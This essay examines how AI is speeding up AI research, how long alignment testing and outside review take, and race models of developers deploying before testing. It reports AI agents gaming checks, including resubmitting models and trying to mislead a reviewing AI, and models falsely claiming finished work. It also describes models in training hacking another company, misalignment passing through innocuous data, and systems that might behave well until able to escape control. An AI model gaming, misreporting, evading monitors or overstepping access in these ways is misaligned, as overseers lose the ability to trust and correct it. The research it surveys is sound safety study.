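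Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how much an eightfold rise in code would raise a researcher's productivity if the new lines were as useful as the old. If coding used to take up half of the researcher's time and AI doesn't help with anything else, the simplest economic model gives an increase of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8 times.

This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got faster, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast for total code to rise eightfold. The time saved would give an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend almost the whole day coding, so coding would need to be only 4.2 times as fast for the same increase, and the uplift would be 3.07.

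The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. If AI made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same work, the true increase in output would be about 4.4-fold and the uplift roughly 2.

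Engineers also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool for visualising a project's tasks. In a more useful case reported by Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent that long on it, so the estimate doesn't mean Claude saved Anthropic four years.

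Kwa estimates that coding agents provide an uplift of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. If research speed scales with uplift to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 would double its speed.

This is far below Cotra's 10. Kwa's estimate is for the spring and Cotra's is for October, so some of the difference may reflect real improvement. Kwa also counted only help with code. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, a tenfold uplift requires the gain in code times the gain in all other work to equal 100. If code output were still eight times the old level, researchers would have to do everything else 12.5 times as fast. With 20 times as much code, they would still have to do the rest 5 times as fast. So Cotra's estimate can be right only if AI also greatly speeds up the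 parts of research that aren't programming.

### Help with judgement

Anthropic's tests show that AI has improved most at reaching a goal that someone else has set. In one test, the model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code has a lot of room for improvement, so these numbers aren't an estimate of how much faster real training could get.

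In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best result possible. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

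Anthropic also tested whether models could choose a good next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion as better in 51 percent of cases when the model was Anthropic's best from November 2025, and in 64 percent when it was Mythos Preview.

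These moments were all selected because the person had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. So models were getting better at spotting poor decisions, but they were still much worse than a researcher who was making good ones.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in the research organisation were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

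If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have had about four times its human workforce. But agents often work in parallel on things that turn out to be useless, and people still have to direct them. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase.

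OpenAI's follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how often agents finished the work that researchers gave them. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

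Completed tasks are better evidence than lines of code or hours of agent time, because they exclude failed attempts. But they don't directly measure how much faster research goes. If 46 percent of these tasks took researchers no time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would finish the whole set about 1.9 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller because researchers have to find out which attempts failed, or larger because an agent that fails may still complete most of a task.

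The tasks in the sample also change as the agents improve. Researchers hand over jobs they expect an agent to manage, which makes the success rate higher than it would be for all research. As agents get better, researchers give them harder jobs, which pushes the rate down. A doubling in seven months is therefore a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the value of the work doubled.

The cost of the AI that researchers used rose faster than the AI's success rate. By the November report, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, about four times as much as in mid-August. Measuring progress by agent use would have shown a fourfold gain in under three months.

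### Why surveys and benchmarks can mislead

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring was the median answer in a poll of 130 people, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, the answer means Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI and a technical staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

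People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The result is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026, because current models are far better and the developers had little practice with AI, but it does show how unreliable such impressions are. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

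Benchmarks don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they mostly test work with clear answers. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured after 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Good tests are also running out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

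Outsiders can get around these problems by counting discoveries, which doesn't require a company's permission. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for a rise in the rate of discovery since language models arrived, using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* The records of new algorithms are the most relevant to AI research, but companies keep many of their best algorithms secret. People searching harder could also produce more discoveries, and a discovery may become public long after AI helped to make it. The method is therefore better at detecting a large, general acceleration than at measuring a recent one inside a single company.

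### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra argues that as models improve, they will speed researchers up even more, and that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's main result can't show whether the acceleration will compound, because it only compares the slopes of two straight lines. One year of scores from a few models isn't enough to distinguish a one-off doubling from the first year of a runaway acceleration.

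Because of diminishing returns, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old rate, and it has to grow even faster for progress to accelerate.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. His view changed most on how much research labour increases when models improve, since a moderate improvement in the models seems to have brought a large increase in labour.

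Davidson changed his mind much less about whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Doubling the pace without a matching increase in chips would rule out the most severe bottlenecks, but milder ones could still appear later. Tadepalli's objection weakens even this inference, because Anthropic may have doubled its pace partly by adding chips. Davidson also points out that anyone who doubts AI's role still has to explain the faster progress. If it came from something like better reasoning training, then research has been producing more progress than people expected, which would also strengthen the feedback loop.

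Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a gain in research effort of about 15 percent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on Anthropic's internal index have recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. As a rough check, a tenfold uplift spread over 29 points is only about 8 percent per point. It would reach 15 percent if the whole gain had come in the last 16 points, which took six to seven months at this pace.

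That is possible. Kwa notes that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so the help from AI was growing quickly. But the calculation starts from Cotra's high estimate of the uplift and treats labour as the only input to research. Both choices make the loop look stronger than it probably is. The internal and public indexes also use different scales, so even a careful version of this calculation would be imprecise.

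The next year of scores should be more informative. If the current trend continues, Anthropic's best model will gain about 29 points by October 2027. A much larger gain, without unusually fast growth in chips, would be good evidence that the acceleration is compounding. But if it is compounding as fast as Cotra's extrapolation implies, superintelligence would arrive at about the same time as that evidence.

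## How much time does it take to keep a rapidly improving system aligned?

If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, its safety staff have about half as long to deal with each improvement. Developers can already remove some well-understood faults in days, but noticing a new kind of fault can take months. Nobody knows how long it would take to make sure a superhuman system is aligned.

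### The work between two generations

Before a developer can safely use a new model to build the next one, people have to test what it can do and how it behaves, find the cause of any problems, retrain the model, and test it again. Outsiders then need to check the results, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead. Companies publish few figures on how long these steps take, so many of the durations here come from METR.

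Measuring one model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The thousand or so test runs could in theory finish in about a day, but staff also have to get the model working with the right tools, restart runs that break, and check whether the model cheated.

Retraining can be quicker. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had one Claude model try to fix ten known faults in an early version of another. The first model tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours.

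Noticing a fault can take far longer than fixing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models in training had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months, and the company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

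Outside review has usually taken a month or more. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, 29 days after the date of the version it examined. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published 67 days after Anthropic released the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR published its review of the section on automated research, part of its eleven-week assessment, 113 days after the cut-off date for the models it covered.

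| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | One time horizon evaluation by METR | At least 1–2 weeks |
| Noticing a fault | Gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters | 11 months |
| Retraining and retesting | Ten known faults, in Chen and colleagues' experiment | About 60 hours |
| Outside review | Sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 days |
| Outside review | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | 67 days |
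| Outside review | Automated research section of the same report | 113 days from the models' cut-off date |
| Public decision | An act of Congress | Several years |

The review times are gaps between dates, so they include waiting and editing as well as work. The last row is Amodei's estimate in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and it means that companies make most of these decisions themselves.

Using the shortest of these times, a developer would need one to two weeks for tests, 60 hours for retraining, another one to two weeks for a full retest, and 29 days for outside review. The whole cycle would take six to nine weeks, provided the developer already knew what was wrong.

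In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Fourteen days is about enough for one METR evaluation if nothing goes wrong. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests as a legal minimum would cover the whole cycle, but not the slower reviews in the table.

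Reviewers have also relied on evidence that arrived after release. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on automated research because of what people had learned about the model since, and said it would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. In a fast takeoff, the model could have helped to build its successor before such evidence arrived.

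### Why tests take longer as models improve

A test can measure the limit of a model's abilities only if it includes tasks the model can't do. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original time horizon measurements took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

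METR needs longer tasks, and it has to pay people to do them to learn how long they take. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. It would also take four working weeks, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for that long. In November METR released an updated set of tests with much longer tasks, but it partly estimated how long people would need.

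Companies have the same problem with their own tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research could no longer distinguish between its strongest models. The company still rated the risk as low, but was noticeably less confident than before.

Testing for bad behaviour is harder still, because some faults may appear only rarely and only after a model has worked for days. Suppose a fault appears in one run out of a thousand. A developer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If each run takes half an hour, that is 1,500 hours of agent work, which a company could finish in an afternoon by running many copies at once. If each run takes three days, it is about 25 years of agent work. With enough chips, a company could still do all the runs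 in parallel, but it would have to wait at least three days for the result and repeat the runs after every attempted fix. Fifty attempts, one after another, would take five months.

Chen and colleagues expect this to make alignment research improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which fixes will work, so that researchers run the long experiments only on the best candidates. Quick tests that reliably predicted the results of slow ones would help even more, but researchers would first have to run enough slow tests to learn which quick ones to trust.

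### How a flaw can pass to the next generation

AI models increasingly write training examples for their successors, grade their successors' answers and help test the new models. A flawed model can therefore pass on its flaw unintentionally. For example, a model that prefers answers that flatter the user may grade them higher, and its successor will learn to flatter.

Flaws can also spread through data that looks harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, and the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. They repeated the experiment with a model they had made misaligned, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model they trained on the remaining numbers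 still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of questions on other subjects.

The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points. This is fairly reassuring, because a developer that trains a new generation from scratch gives it a different starting point. Developers could also use an unrelated model to write or grade training data. But neither precaution would stop a flaw from passing through the content of the examples or through biased grades.

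Researchers designed consistency training to improve alignment by teaching a model to respond the same way when someone rephrases a request or adds pressure. It can make the model less prone to flattery and jailbreaks, but Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that it can also reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has.

A model might also cheat when its job is to make another model safer. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in 1,601 attempts by AI agents to fix alignment faults and found it in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in case random variation raised its score. In ten, it wrote training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight, some of which overlap with the other groups, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But they point out that these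 agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence of what an agent more determined to cheat could do.

If each generation helps to check the next, an undetected error can undermine every later check. If each check has a 95 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that ten checks in a row are all right is about 60 percent.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

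The main hope for keeping up is that AI will also speed up alignment research. The earlier experiment in which Claude agents beat two human researchers at supervising a stronger model was one sign that it can. Chen and colleagues tried a task closer to a developer's daily work, removing ten common faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could read each other's results but couldn't copy a stronger model's answers or see the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following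 instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also improved the models' results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven faults. The agents found a better method for each fault, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

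The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. A fairer conclusion is that agents can try far more ideas than people can, at least when a computer can score them. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

The 60-hour experiment is the closest to what a developer would need in a takeoff, because a weaker model worked on a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, and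 nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

### The trouble with checking it

All of this works because someone had already identified the faults and written tests for them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that the most important parts of alignment research have no such tests. A company can't find out whether a very powerful AI would seize control by giving it the chance. It has to judge from weaker models, honesty tests and signals inside the model. Bowkis and colleagues think that people are systematically bad at such judgements, and that AI agents trained on human approval will learn to make the mistakes people don't notice.

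Their argument doesn't depend on the agents plotting anything. An agent might reveal to the model that someone is testing it just by naming a file "scheming_test.py", a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. The agents could also produce more evidence than people can read, or arguments that people can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that the agents will make similar mistakes, because they share training data and often the same underlying model. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand, but if they share the same blind spot, all three will miss it in one case in ten. A developer who wrongly assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the chance of missing the flaw by a factor of a hundred.

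Some evidence from late 2026 supports this objection. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment didn't have to design good tests.

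Models also misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. People can easily catch this in coding tasks, but it would be much harder to catch in an argument about whether the next model is safe.

Human researchers also make bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because someone eventually runs the right experiment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, since they might discover their mistake by deploying a misaligned AI.

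Their argument shows that a large volume of AI-written safety research is a poor reason for confidence unless people have time to check the parts that matter most. It isn't meant to show that automated alignment research will fail, and I don't think it does.

### An illustration: when part of the work can't go faster

Suppose 30 percent of a developer's safety work can't be sped up, perhaps because it consists of long test runs, outside review and people reading arguments. Suppose also that AI makes the other 70 percent go ten times as fast. The work then takes 37 percent of the original time (30 plus 7), so it goes only 2.7 times as fast overall. The shares are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

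| Share of the work that can't be sped up | Overall speed-up if the rest goes 10 times as fast | If the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

In the example from the first section, each generation of models arrived 30 percent sooner than the last, and a developer that needed four months of safety work per model kept up through the fourth interval. With a 2.7-fold speed-up, the same work takes about a month and a half, and the developer keeps up through the sixth. If AI did its part instantly, the developer would keep up for only one more interval. If the share of the work that AI can't speed up fell to 10 percent, and AI still did the rest ten times as fast, the developer would keep up for two more.

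The same arithmetic applies to capability research, which also has parts that AI can't speed up. Safety work falls behind if those parts make up a larger share of it than of capability research. They probably do, because computers can measure progress in capabilities more easily than progress in safety.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

People who prefer a slow takeoff often argue that it gives developers practice. Developers can discover deception or cheating in a system too weak to do much damage, learn how to prevent it, and apply the lesson to the next system. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what worked before should still work.

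Yudkowsky has long replied that this may fail at the most important step, when a system first becomes able to escape human control and so has options that earlier systems lacked. Before that, a system might behave well in every test because it would gain nothing by misbehaving, or because it recognises the tests. Developers would then not learn whether their methods had worked until they had built a system able to overpower them, and they might not get a second attempt.

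Chen and colleagues' results support the first view for small steps. Their methods carried over to larger models, and Claude Sonnet 5 could improve a model two points ahead of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But people could still inspect and retrain every model involved, so we can't learn much from the experiments about Yudkowsky's critical step. The earlier result on supervising stronger models also didn't carry over cleanly even to full-scale models.

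Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict the faults of one generation of models using only what developers knew about earlier ones. This would at least test how well lessons transfer between generations. Researchers could try it on past models and count how many new faults the AI missed. Many misses would be a strong reason to slow down, while few would let developers be more confident about the next ordinary step. However, the test would cover only models that people could control.

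A slow takeoff helps because smaller steps make it more likely that old alignment methods will work on the next model, and longer intervals between steps give people time to find out when they don't. But developers still have to get the critical step right the first time.

### What extra time is for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins its case for slowing down with a question about earlier proposals to pause: "what would you do with the extra time?" Amodei thinks there was no good answer in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk, if developers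 used the time for alignment.

The 2026 experiments support part of this. Chen and colleagues needed agents that could read research, write code and run experiments for days, which no model could do in 2023. If AI makes safety work 2.7 times as fast, as in the illustration, a year of delay now allows as much safety work as 2.7 years did before.

But the comparison with bacteria also counts against Amodei's argument. If researchers could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about superintelligence from the models of 2026, especially if AI makes many years of progress in one. Amodei could answer that today's models already deceive and cheat, so researchers can at least study the right kinds of behaviour. That seems true of known faults, but it is less reassuring about faults that appear only in systems smarter than the people testing them.

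Amodei may also underrate what a pause in 2023 could have achieved outside the laboratory. Governments could have hired experts, and evaluators could have built longer tests and agreed on how to get access to unreleased models. Much of this work takes years and doesn't require a powerful model. But as Amodei argues elsewhere, it was hard to persuade lawmakers to act, or to design good rules, before the dangers had appeared.

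Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. This partly answers a different claim, because a risk can be greatly reduced, for example from 30 percent to 10 percent, without becoming very small. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

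Amodei's more modest claim is plausible. Two years would be enough for about a dozen full cycles of testing, retraining and outside review, and evaluators could use the time to build tests for the longer tasks that models can now do. They could also review each model before it helps to build the next one, instead of months later. The stronger claim depends on solving problems such as how to check research that people can't follow. Nobody knows how many steps remain to solve them, so there is little basis for saying the work will take two years rather than ten.

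## Why might developers deploy first and test later?

Testing takes time, so a developer that tests for longer than its rivals may fall behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build a powerful AI first.

### The race model

Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the losing teams took.

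A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and μ (mu). A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when μ is large, capability matters more than dropping precautions.

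Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ | Δ / e |

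If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and e and μ both equal 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowered its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.5 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But in the 50 percent of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it would also lose 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent.

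If the same teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it took more, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake it. The average lead is a third of a point, so the average safety level is a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If they know only their own capability | If they know everyone's |
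|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Hostility raises the risk because teams have more to lose if a rival wins. Extra teams usually raise it too. When teams know nothing, cutting safety by a given amount increases a team's chance of winning equally, however many rivals it has. But a team with four rivals would win only a fifth of the time without the cut, so it is less likely to face the danger it has added than a team with fewer rivals.

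Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, while a team that doesn't know where it stands behaves like an average contestant. There are two exceptions. In the second row, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Extra teams reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took few precautions.

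### What later work adds

In this 2013 model, the smallest lead is enough to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also studies races in which a small lead only improves a state's chances. In those races, learning about a rival's capability makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but harder if they discover they are close. So the 2013 model doesn't establish that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

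Safety warnings can also reveal progress. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, it also told its rivals that it had built such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows that a rival may speed up after such a warning even if it believes the danger is real. Developers with the most valuable leads lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. But if a developer's only reason to speak is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, its warnings still reduce the overall risk. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

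*To regulate or not* (2019) extends the race over many rounds, in which teams that ignore safety save money and move faster. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played this kind of game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

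The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. An exploratory analysis found that one player's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that the other would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback in the game hit only the player who had taken the risks, so we can learn little from it about how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

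Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show that companies may race even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Suppose the prize is worth 20 to a company, a catastrophe costs it 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. Building the AI is then worth 14 − 30 = −16, so the company would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −30, while joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 7 − 30 = −23. Even if joining raised the risk to 33 percent, the company would do better by racing. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work (2026), this helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it.

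Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster companies might develop AI when they race. In one example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed one rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. The 18 months and 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so only the comparison between the two cases is a result.

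In Gan's model, companies acting together would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for arriving early, and much less from companies ignoring the danger they create for others. This result follows partly from Gan's choice to set the prize's sensitivity to speed so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research.

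In Gan's example, companies would offset part of the benefit of better safety research by going faster. Research that added to safety knowledge 25 percent faster would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept to their old speed. Because they would speed up, the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

These models leave out a lot. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and precautions never help them win, though a more reliable product might sell better. The teams also agree about the danger, whereas real companies disagree. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent will keep going long after one that puts it at 30 percent would like to stop, so the most optimistic developer may set the pace for the rest.

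### Commercial and national pressure in 2026

Employees at the leading companies describe a pressure much like the one in the models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 of them had signed a petition for an international way to control the pace of AI. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

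Frequent releases leave little time for checking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. Even the shortest full cycle of testing, retraining and outside review in the previous section would take six to nine weeks, most of that interval. A company can test one model while it trains the next, but its safety staff then have to work on both, and they may find a fault in the older model after the newer one has inherited it.

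Delay is also expensive. Companies order chips based on the sales they expect. If a release slips by a quarter, the revenue comes later, but the company must still pay for its chips and data centres on schedule.

Investors add to this pressure. According to Axios, expectations about AI support roughly 40 percent of the stock market, and a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. None of this proves that a company cut a particular test to please investors, but each month of caution costs a company in this position money.

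Governments have mostly encouraged speed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recall that one of President Trump's first acts in office was to rescind an order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies. Six months later, the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". Company leaders also cite foreign rivals, and Amodei argues that if democracies don't build the technology, authoritarian powers may end up with it.

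*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. Racing would also encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. But a state that is behind doesn't always gain by rushing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when two states are only moderately hostile, the weaker one doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

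### Using a model before anyone has tested it

A developer can benefit from a model without releasing it. Anthropic says that handing more of its AI development to its own models is speeding up its work, so each day it leaves a new model unused, it works more slowly than it could.

How much progress a company loses by testing first depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, because researchers can keep using the old one while they wait. Suppose a new model would make research 20 percent faster. A company that tests it for 60 days before using it loses 12 days of progress at the old pace. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 60 days. Developers are therefore most tempted to skip the tests when a model can speed up AI research the most, which is also when an undetected fault could do the most damage.

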